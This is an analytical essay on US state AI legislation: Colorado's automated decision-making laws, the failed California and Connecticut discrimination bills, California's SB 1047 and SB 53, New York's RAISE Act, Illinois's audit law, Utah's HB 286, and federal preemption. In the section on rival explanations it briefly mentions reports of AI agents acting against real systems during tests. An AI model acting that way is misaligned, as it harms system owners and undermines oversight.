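The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data and produces output used to make or guide decisions about individuals. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven areas. The 2024 act also covered an eighth, legal services. To meet the new threshold, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring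 people. The 2024 act required only that the output could alter the outcome.

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. From 1 January 2027, the program's developer must tell the chain what the program is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and when not to use it. The chain must tell applicants that it uses the program, which it can do with a prominent link near the application form. If the chain rejects an applicant, it has thirty days to describe the decision and the program's role in it in plain language. The applicant can then ask for the program's name and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.

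She can also have factual errors corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the program's output. This standard is stricter than the one in California's SB 947. But the chain has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with 50,000 applicants a year may well say that it is not.

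The 2024 act also entitled the applicant to the principal reasons for the decision, whereas the new text requires only an account of the program's role. The chain does not have to check whether it rejects one group more often than another. At the signing, Senate President James Coleman, another sponsor, said he had applied for a job and heard nothing, then applied again two weeks later "as James, not Rashad" and got it, CBS News reported. Coleman noticed the difference because he made the comparison himself. If software had screened him, a notice about the first application would have told him little more than that software played a part.

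Unlike its predecessor, the 2024 act, the law covers people outside Colorado whom a business evaluates for an opportunity in the state, such as a Nebraskan who applies for a job in Denver. National Law Review describes the law as broader than its predecessor because its definition of a consumer includes employees and job applicants, but the 2024 act already covered employment decisions about Colorado residents. Including workers does extend coverage compared with the Colorado Privacy Act, which mostly leaves them out.

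The treatment of small firms has changed more. The 2024 act exempted most deployers with fewer than fifty employees from the heaviest paperwork, while SB 26-189 applies to any business in Colorado that deploys the technology. A bakery with six employees that uses a screening tool it bought must give the notices, explain rejections and keep compliance records for three years. The 2024 act would also have required the notices and an appeal, so the bakery's main new burden is keeping records, and it no longer owes a duty of care.

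Some large organisations have fewer obligations than the bakery. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The hospital chain in the earlier hiring examples might therefore have no obligations under the Colorado law to the nurses it rejected. Lenders can rely on the notices they already send under federal law if those notices cover the same information.

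Only the attorney general can enforce the act, who must usually give a company sixty days to cure a violation before acting. That right to cure expires in 2030. A company cannot use a contract to make a vendor or customer pay for the company's own discrimination.

### Virginia and Connecticut

Virginia's legislature, which Democrats controlled by narrow margins, passed HB 2094 in February 2025. The bill followed Colorado's model but applied more narrowly, imposing its main duties only when an AI system's output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March.

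Besides citing the overlap with existing law, he wrote in his veto message that the bill would discourage new jobs and investment in Virginia. He also wrote that its framework was too rigid for a fast-changing industry and would most heavily burden small firms and start-ups without large compliance departments. He pointed to his own executive order on AI in state government as a better way to set safeguards.

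In Connecticut, opposition from Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, stalled Senator James Maroney's SB 2 twice. The state Senate passed the bill 24 to 12 in April 2024, but Lamont made it known that he would veto it, and the House never voted. Lamont was uneasy about one state regulating a young industry by itself. Maroney softened the bill and tried again in 2025. The Senate passed it 32 to 4, but Lamont still objected and it died in the House.

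Lamont signed a different bill, SB 5, in May 2026. It combines several narrower measures and does not contain the term "algorithmic discrimination."

### California's repeated attempts

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Democrat, has carried versions of a broad bill since 2023. Her AB 2930 would have required assessments for bias in areas including housing, credit and employment. In August 2024 the Senate narrowed it to employment, but it still died without a floor vote.

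Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018. The bill covered roughly the same areas as Colorado's 2024 act, plus criminal justice, and required developers to test their systems for bias. The Assembly passed it by 50 to 16, and two Senate committees approved it by 11 to 2 and 5 to 2, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025). On 12 September 2025, in the last hours of that year's session, Bauer-Kahan postponed it until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) said the pause would allow talks with opponents and with the governor's office.

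The bill had more than 70 opponents. LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* lists large technology companies and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but also hospitals and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. The council estimated that the bill would cost the state up to $300 million a year, and a judicial official warned that courts might lose the software they use to assess defendants before trial. Legislative staff also expected the bill to cost state and local agencies and the courts hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet the state's Department of Technology had reported in May that no state agency used a high-risk automated system. If that was right, state agencies would not have faced much of the expected cost.

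Late amendments in 2025 had already exempted generative AI models and postponed audits of developers to 2030. These changes helped the big AI companies more than organisations such as hospitals and courts, because the bill still covered the screening and scoring tools they use.

AB 1018 came back in August 2026 in a much reduced form. The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) reports that the amendments of 21 August removed the impact assessments and third-party audits and limited several duties to decisions that go against someone. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) reproduces the text after a second round of cuts on 28 August. That text defines an "adverse outcome" in almost the same words as Colorado's SB 26-189.

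| | Colorado SB 24-205 | Colorado SB 26-189 | California AB 1018, 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes; a posted notice is enough | Yes; a notice on a website is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Principal reasons | The system's role | The system's role and, on request, the key parameters behind the outcome |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable | Yes |
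| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and certain other public bodies |
| Outcome | Replaced before it took effect | House passed it 57 to 6; governor signed | No final Senate vote |

The last recorded action on AB 1018, on 30 August, made it ready for a final Senate vote. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) for 31 August and 1 September lists Assembly bills in number order and skips from AB 982 to AB 1099, so the Senate took no action on AB 1018 that day. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, confirms in its *Bill Tracker* that the bill missed the deadline and is dead. The two-year session has ended, so Bauer-Kahan cannot simply revive it again.

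Amendments limited AB 2930 to one sector and removed the assessments and audits from AB 1018, but both bills still died. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the broad bills would have passed if they had required less.

### Costs that each business can see

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. When a few bear the costs and many benefit, those few organise and the beneficiaries mostly don't. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because such a law usually needs a skilled advocate to rouse the public, often after a scandal. When both costs and benefits are spread widely, nobody has much reason to organise, and a law needs broad popular support.

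Broad discrimination laws have been harder to pass than the frontier acts, the opposite of what a quick application of this typology would suggest. The frontier acts should face more resistance because their costs fall on a handful of very rich companies, while a discrimination law spreads its costs over thousands of businesses.

The account works better if it considers what each business pays and whether it already belongs to a lobby. Suppose the 10,000 employers from the earlier example each spend $5,000 a year on assessments, for a total of $50 million. Suppose the law also prevents 2,000 wrongful rejections a year that would have cost the applicants $30,000 each. The benefit is $60 million, which exceeds the cost, so the law is worth having. But if a million people apply for these jobs, each can expect to gain only $60, and nobody knows which 2,000 would otherwise be wrongly rejected.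 Each employer knows it will have to pay $5,000, and it probably belongs to a chamber of commerce whose staff review bills as part of their job.

The 70 opponents of AB 1018 fit this pattern. Because the bill was broad, they included hospitals, lenders and courts, which had little in common except that the bill would cost them money. A broad bill can also draw opposition from within the state government, because a government that uses scoring software is also a deployer.

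SB 947 is harder for the theory to explain. It covers every private employer in California, and the state's Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, yet the Senate gave it final approval on the day that AB 1018 ran out of time. Its requirements are easier to avoid, since an employer has few obligations under the bill if a manager makes the decision to fire someone. The workers it protects are also easier to organise than rejected tenants, who have no equivalent of the unions' members, money and staff in the capitol. The state's union federation sponsored the bill, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

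That can only be part of the answer, because a powerful union, the state branch of the Service Employees International Union, also sponsored AB 1018, together with the advocacy group TechEquity. But the union's members would have shared the benefits with every borrower, patient and student in the state, which may have made the bill a lower priority for the labour movement as a whole.

### What happens if the legislature does nothing

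The contrast between Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's AB 1018 is harder to explain by cost, because their requirements were similar by the end of August. More likely, businesses in the two states were comparing the bills with different alternatives.

If Colorado's legislators had not acted in May 2026, the duty of care and the impact assessments would have taken effect on 30 June, although the attorney general's pause on enforcement would have eased the burden. SB 26-189 was much less demanding. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the Colorado Technology Association and the state's hospital association testified for it at the Senate committee hearing on 5 May. The committee voted 5 to 0.

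The Orange County Business Council called the August amendments "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because it would add a new state framework for compliance and liability. If California's legislators did nothing, there would be no such statute, so even a light law would be an added burden.

Two cases cannot prove this, and they differ in other ways. Colorado's working group had months to negotiate, while AB 1018 came off the Senate's inactive list ten days before the session ended. AB 1018 would also have let more public bodies sue. Still, the comparison suggests that Colorado's 2024 act, though it never took effect, gave businesses a reason to want a weaker law. Without that act, SB 26-189 might have stalled as AB 1018 did.

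### Overlap with civil rights law

Illinois is a good place to test Youngkin's complaint that existing law already covered the problem. HB 3773, which Governor Pritzker signed in August 2024, overlaps with existing law about as much as an AI discrimination law can. It amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main civil rights statute, which already banned employment discrimination.

Under the amendment, in force since 1 January 2026, an employer violates the act if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. It may not use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group, and it must tell workers when it uses AI for these decisions. A worker does not have to prove intent, and can take a complaint to the state's human rights department and eventually to court.

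Illinois enacted a rule against discriminatory impact, with private enforcement, in the same summer that businesses were attacking Colorado's. Overlap with existing law does not explain why other bills failed, since HB 3773 overlapped the most and still passed. The overlap probably helped it, because employers' lawyers already knew the Human Rights Act's procedures and tests. The amendment also did not require anyone to write an impact assessment or set up a risk programme. AB 2930 had a similar scope after the Senate cut it back to employment in the same month, but it kept its assessments.

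California made a comparable change without passing a bill. Its Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under the state's employment discrimination law, issued regulations, effective October 2025, for employers' automated tools. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) complained that the definition of an automated system was too broad, but there was no floor vote for it to lobby against.

The overlap argument can also be answered on its merits. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who has audited algorithms for discrimination, told CalMatters in the article LAist republished that technology companies and their customers often believe discrimination law does not apply when the discrimination comes from software. Amending the old law is a simple way to correct that belief, but it helps rejected applicants find out that software was involved only if it also requires notice, as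 the Illinois law does.

### Vague terms and small firms

Critics of Colorado's 2024 act were right that its terms were vague, since nobody could say beforehand which measure of fairness the attorney general would apply. But vague terms have not stopped other bills. The California Chamber of Commerce criticized SB 947 for its undefined standards, and it passed with the word "primarily" undefined. Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, relies on phrases such as "commercially reasonable" and "non-de minimis", and only six members of the state's House voted against it. Businesses seem to mind vagueness mainly where a wrong guess has serious consequences. Under the 2024 act, the central duty was unclear and a mistake could mean a finding of discrimination, whereas a mistake under the new law usually means a defective notice and sixty days to correct it.

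Concerns about the cost to small firms came up everywhere, but easing the requirements for those firms did not save the bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Polis in 2024 that SB 24-205 could keep small businesses from using the AI tools that help them compete with larger rivals. That act spared small firms most of the paperwork, and Texas's HB 1709 exempted them, yet both failed. SB 26-189 has no exemption by size, and it passed easily. Small firms make sympathetic witnesses, and the burden on them was probably real, but exempting them does not end opposition from hospitals and banks.

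### Party, and the fear of losing investment

Party predicts how individual legislators vote but is a poor predictor of which bills become law. The four senators who voted against AB 1018 in committee in 2025 were all Republicans. Yet Democrats control both chambers and the governor's office in California, Connecticut and Colorado, and the broad bills stalled in all three. When Colorado rewrote its law, several Republican senators sponsored the bill.

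The investment explanation fits governors better. Polis, Lamont and Youngkin disagree about much, but each worried publicly about driving business away. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* reports that Colorado had dropped out of the top ten in CNBC's ranking of states for business, and that Polis and others linked the new AI law to making the state competitive again. A governor answers for the whole state's economy and can block a bill alone, which helps explain how Connecticut's SB 2 could win 32 votes in the Senate and still not become law.

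Fear of losing investment hardly varies among governors, so it doesn't easily explain why some bills stalled and others passed. Pritzker and Newsom want investment as much as anyone, yet Pritzker signed HB 3773 and Newsom signed SB 947. A governor who dislikes a bill for some other reason can also always cite jobs. The fear probably decides outcomes when many local employers in different industries voice it at once, which a broad bill is very likely to prompt.

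### What civil rights and labour groups say

Supporters of the broad bills mostly deny that they drafted them badly. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told CalMatters that more lobbyists tried to kill AB 1018 in its last week in 2025 than she had seen on any other AI bill. She thought the bill could have passed, and attributed the decision to pause it to a wish to work with the governor. In her view, the two sides disagree about whether these tools should face basic testing at all, and technology companies can spend without limit to avoid it. Bauer-Kahan called the bill one of the most important things legislators could do for civil rights, according to Smart Cities Dive.

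Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) broadly agrees that the industry's concerns helped stop the bill that year. Gordon's account explains the bill's failure in August 2026 less well, because the testing requirement she was defending had largely been removed by then. Technology money is also an unlikely explanation for the opposition of the state's courts.

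Supporters responded to defeat in different ways. In Colorado, the American Civil Liberties Union's state branch and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition testified for SB 26-189, although it removed the duty of care that the 2024 act was written to create. A communications workers' local, the Boulder labour council and Consumer Reports asked for amendments. Nobody on the official list opposed the bill outright. Groups that had seen the 2024 act delayed and its enforcement halted may have preferred a right to an explanation from January 2027 to a duty of care that might never apply.

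California's unions pushed for workplace rules and won strict ones. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counts both SB 947 and AB 1883 as victories. AB 1883 restricts employers' use of AI surveillance to collect neural data or read workers' emotions, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026). California's legislators were evidently willing to ban conduct when the ban covered only one relationship, such as employment, and an organised group supported it. Tenants, borrowers and patients had no equivalent bill.

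### The same order in Europe

The European Union is a useful comparison for testing explanations based on American politics, because it has no governors competing for investment as American governors do. Opponents there could still argue that new rules would overlap with existing law. EU directives already ban racial discrimination and several kinds of discrimination at work, including indirect discrimination, which roughly corresponds to disparate impact. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and public benefits. It also has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models.

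The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and European leaders had grown worried about competitiveness. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026 as planned.

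The EU case closely resembles the American pattern, but the EU did enact the broad duties and has only postponed them. Its experience is therefore more useful for understanding the years between a broad law's passage and its enforcement than for judging whether such a law can pass. In that time, thousands of companies have to prepare and officials have to write the standards, and both have reasons to ask for a delay. The rules for general-purpose models applied to far fewer companies, several of which already had safety policies they could adapt.

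## How frontier reporting bills were scoped to pass

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote two bills on catastrophic risk from AI. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The author, the governor and the threshold of 10^26 operations were the same both times, so comparing the bills helps isolate what changed the outcome. Both were narrow, but SB 53 demanded much less of the companies it covered.

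### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down, which Michigan Public (2024) called a "kill switch". Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties and damage of similar gravity.

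| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions | Reasonable measures against critical harm, including a shutdown capability | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed unless the framework rules it out |
| Independent audit | Yes | No |
| Keeping the rules up to date | A new Board of Frontier Models could change which models the law covers | The Department of Technology advises the legislature |
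| Companies that rent out computing power | Must check whether customers intend to train a covered model | No duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 also added a public report at each release and confidential summaries of the risk from models that a company uses only internally.

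The penalties in SB 1047 and SB 53 differed in size and in what triggered them. SB 1047 would have penalised a developer whose model killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety, and the attorney general could also have sought damages. Because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been at least about $10 million. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its reporting duties or its own framework, but not for the harm itself.

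Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can give expert-level help with a chemical weapon and that its safeguards often fail. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to block the release. SB 53 allows the developer to publish a summary of the results and release the model the same day, if the developer's own framework requires only that it weigh such results against a model's benefits.

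### Newsom's reasons for the veto

SB 1047 had little trouble in the legislature. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute, a website about the state's plans for public computing. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which called Governor Newsom's veto a setback in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. After it was amended, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

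In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. It applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions. It was also not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only law might well be justified.

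SB 53 does not resolve the first two objections in Newsom's veto message. It keeps the compute threshold, with late amendments removing foundation models below it, and it does not distinguish between high-risk and harmless uses. Taken literally, those objections call for a law that covers more models, or one that regulates uses as the Colorado act did. But Newsom also complained of stringent standards, and SB 53 has hardly any of its own. He began the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he shared other governors' concern about investment.

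### The expert report and the September amendments

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for the empirical analysis that he said the bill lacked. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, in June 2025, argued for transparency about risks and safeguards, a system for reporting incidents, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had concealed their own research on smoking and cancer.

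The report did not endorse any bill, but Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on it within weeks. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested the report had perhaps given him "the green light". The report also made a second veto harder to justify, because Newsom had commissioned it and the bill now followed its advice.

The Senate had already passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 on 28 May, before Wiener added the frontier developers' main reporting duties. That unanimous vote therefore shows little about support for the law Newsom signed. The text that mattered came from amendments of 5 September 2025, in the last days of the session. The Assembly committee's analysis explains that they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Among other changes, the amendments:

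- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
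- made assessments of internal use confidential
- barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves

Some of these changes went against the working group's advice. The group had discussed independent evaluation in its report, and it wanted ways to revise thresholds as the technology changed. A yearly recommendation to the legislature is a weak substitute for an attorney general who could revise them by rule.

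Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. The Senate Rules Committee (2025) still listed eight opponents on 9 September, including trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, though some groups may not have had time to reconsider after the amendments. Supporters included the state's union federation, the University of California and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

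Hospitals and courts both opposed AB 1018, but neither appears on SB 53's list of eight opponents, because SB 53 imposed no direct costs on them. The state's own costs were also small. The Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year, far less than the Judicial Council's estimate for AB 1018.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8 the next day, according to the bill record at Plural Policy. (Fisher Phillips and others reported an early Assembly count of 45 to 7.) More senators voted against the final bill than had voted against the stricter bill in May 2024, so Wiener probably needed most of the concessions to win the governor's signature rather than legislators' votes.

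### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The version it passed, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was closer to SB 1047 than New York's final law is. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

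New York governors often sign a bill only if legislators agree to amend it later. This gives them leverage that Newsom lacked once SB 1047 reached his desk. Hochul used it to remove the ban on dangerous releases, reduce the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and bring most of the text into line with California's law. The legislators kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and the requirement for detailed frameworks.

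The history of New York's audit requirement is less clear. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that the legislature passed a requirement similar to Illinois's and that negotiators quietly removed it. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes New York's version as requiring a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but the amended law requires no audits.

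The NYU centre attributes the loss of the audit to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by technology investors, announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores in his campaign for Congress. A group of parents urged Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. The lobbying clearly mattered, but so did the timing, because by December Hochul could point to a law that another large state had enacted and a leading developer had endorsed. She would have had to justify each departure from it.

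### How Illinois got its audits

Repeated weakening by legislators does not fully explain why the three frontier bills passed. Illinois's law added a yearly audit, yet it passed more easily than SB 53. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The Daily Herald reported that the five opponents were all Republican senators. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law.

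The trade associations opposed the audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a committee on 20 May 2026 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, WTTW reported. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a similar complaint. Their complaint has some merit, because nobody has settled what a competent safety audit of a frontier model involves. But the auditor mainly checks whether a company kept its own promises. This is subjective only where the promises are vague, and the company can make them clearer.

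This also helps explain why the laboratories could accept an audit in Illinois when several of them had fought SB 1047. An auditor under SB 1047 would have checked compliance with a law that required reasonable precautions and banned unreasonable risks, so an unfavourable finding could have supported a case that the model was too dangerous. An unfavourable finding in Illinois is not direct evidence of whether the model is dangerous, and a company with a cautious legal department can largely avoid such findings.

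By 2026 the other duties were also easier to meet, because a developer that already published a framework for California would have few new documents to write. The audit was the main extra burden.

Illinois legislators may have worried less about losing companies, because the leading laboratories are based in California. This cannot be the whole explanation, since those laboratories are not based in New York either and its law requires no audit. Even so, the Illinois vote casts doubt on whether Wiener had to give up as much as he did. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, two years before the 2030 start date of the audits California dropped.

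### What each choice bought and cost

The three acts share seven choices that made them easier to pass. Each also reduced the protection they offer.

| Choice | Political gain | Loss of protection |
|---|---|---|
| High compute and revenue thresholds | Hospitals, courts and most businesses have no compliance costs to lobby against | Smaller developers and efficient but dangerous models escape most or all duties |
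| Reporting instead of prior approval | No official can hold up a product launch | The state may learn of a danger only after release |
| Companies write their own frameworks | Legislators avoid technical disputes, and companies can reuse existing policies | The strictness of the rules depends on each company |
| Enforcement by the attorney general | Companies need not fear class actions under the acts | Enforcement depends on one office's budget and priorities |
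| Capped penalties | Companies can calculate their worst case | A rich company can afford to pay |
| Confidential incident reports | Companies risk less bad publicity and fewer leaked secrets | Customers and researchers cannot learn which company had an incident |
| Text aligned with other states | Companies can use mostly the same documents everywhere | States copy each other's gaps |

Some of these choices cannot explain why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not, because both bills used the same compute threshold and relied on the attorney general. Those features may have kept opponents few, but Newsom still did not sign SB 1047. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in that it requires reporting instead of banning release, lets developers write their own frameworks and sets lower penalties.

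The higher revenue threshold probably reduced protection more than it helped the bill pass. Under the earlier version of SB 53, the developer in the earlier example, which had $200 million in revenue, would have had to follow a framework and publish risk assessments. Raising the threshold to $500 million exempted it from both requirements. The $100 million threshold had already excluded ordinary businesses, and a company that spends $140 million on a single training run can presumably afford to write a safety plan.

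Similar wording across state laws appeals to companies and governors. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", which weakens the complaint that states are creating a patchwork. But a drafting compromise in one state then becomes the default in the next. For example, all three laws don't require a developer to report stolen model weights until someone is hurt, a condition that a Republican legislator in Utah left out of his bill.

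### Utah's HB 286

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and a former sales manager at Google and Workday, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in January 2026. The bill used the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and would have required large developers to publish safety plans, summarise their risk assessments and report incidents within fifteen days. As introduced, it also required a child protection plan from any large developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors, according to WritingPartners' copy of the text.

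HB 286 was stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. The introduced text required a report of any theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. It protected any employee of a frontier developer who reported dangers, not just those who work on risk. The Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, notes that employees who suffered retaliation could have sued for double back pay. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation was $3 million. But the bill had no audit requirement, duty of care or power to block a release, so it belongs with the narrow and light laws.

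A House committee recommended Utah's HB 286 by 8 to 0, with two members absent, according to its report to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The one-sentence memo gave no reasons. The bill never received a final vote.

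PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, a log of the bill's progress, shows that the House "circled" the bill (set it aside on the floor) on 5 February, a week before the memo that is usually said to have stopped it. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo first. The White House may still have caused the delay. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 15 February, reported that officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 3 March and, on 6 March, filed it with the bills that had not passed. The log shows that the bill never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that it died in the Senate.

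House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand some of the administration's concerns about states making rules that touch on national security. Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) reports that Republican leaders objected specifically to regulating the development of AI, because developers might move to countries with laxer laws. Fiefia replied that the bill did not tell anyone how to build a model. The text did leave technical choices to the developers, but a law about frontier developers is bound to concern development in some sense, so no redrafting could have avoided the leaders' objection.

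Utah's HB 286 challenges the idea that narrow scope gets a bill passed. Its limited scope may well have helped it through committee without a dissenting vote, but it did not help against the White House, which objected to the state legislating on the subject at all. Supporters could not bargain as Wiener had in California, because the White House did not ask for a higher threshold or a lower penalty.

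The Senate might have rejected HB 286 even without the White House memo. Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which Schultz had promised to advance, passed the House by 68 to 1 but failed in the Senate on 5 March, according to PRIA. The dispute did not visibly hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, though many issues affect a primary.

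### Rival explanations for the successes

Apart from narrow scope, the most obvious explanation for which bills passed is support from the AI laboratories. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which failed. Anthropic backed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill. But the two explanations overlap, because companies are more likely to support a bill that requires little of them. The Secure AI Project and its allies, who supported SB 53, called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter that the Senate Rules Committee quotes.

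A developer that already publishes a safety framework also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same. Wiener's office made this argument in a California State Senate press release, saying that SB 53 would turn voluntary commitments into law and "establish a level playing field". Support from a laboratory makes it harder for trade associations to claim that a bill would drive the industry away, a claim that matters most to governors. Such support probably made a signature more likely in California. In Illinois, where nearly every legislator voted for the bill, it may have helped keep the audit requirement in the text.

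Public alarm over AI incidents fits the timing less well. Schwab and colleagues cite a database that recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, so concern may have been rising as the bills advanced. But the accounts of AI agents acting against real systems during tests appeared in July 2026, after the Illinois legislature had voted and long after California and New York had enacted their laws. SB 1047 also had enough support in the legislature in 2024, when there were fewer incidents. Alarm may help put a bill on the agenda, but it does not explain why Newsom signed one of Wiener's bills and not the other.

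Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states that enacted frontier laws. But they also controlled both in California when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so Democratic control does not guarantee enactment. Some Republican legislators have also supported frontier laws. In the Illinois House, every Republican who voted on SB 315 supported it. In a joint letter quoted by Mintz (2026), Republican state lawmakers objected to officials' attempts to make Utah and other states abandon AI safety bills.

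Party matters more because of the White House's influence over Republican leaders. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed a bill called the AI Bill of Rights, and the state Senate passed it. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to bring it to a vote and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The administration has much less influence over legislative leaders in California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors of Fiefia's HB 286 had nobody to negotiate with in Utah, but in one of those states they could probably have negotiated over penalties and deadlines, as Wiener did.

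## Whether state laws survive federal preemption and the courts

The White House could press Utah's legislators to drop HB 286, but it could not have cancelled the law if they had enacted it. Congress can displace a state AI law by passing a law of its own, and a court can strike one down for violating the Constitution. Some federal officials claim that agencies can also displace state laws, but critics dispute this.

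Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by stating in an act which ones it displaces. If it does not, a court may still find implied preemption, either because federal law leaves no room for state law on a subject or because the two conflict. They conflict if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

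An agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress authorized the agency to issue it. An agency's opinion that federal law preempts state law carries much less weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company relied on the Food and Drug Administration's statement that its approval of drug labels preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court refused to defer to that statement and upheld the damages awarded to a patient who had lost her forearm.

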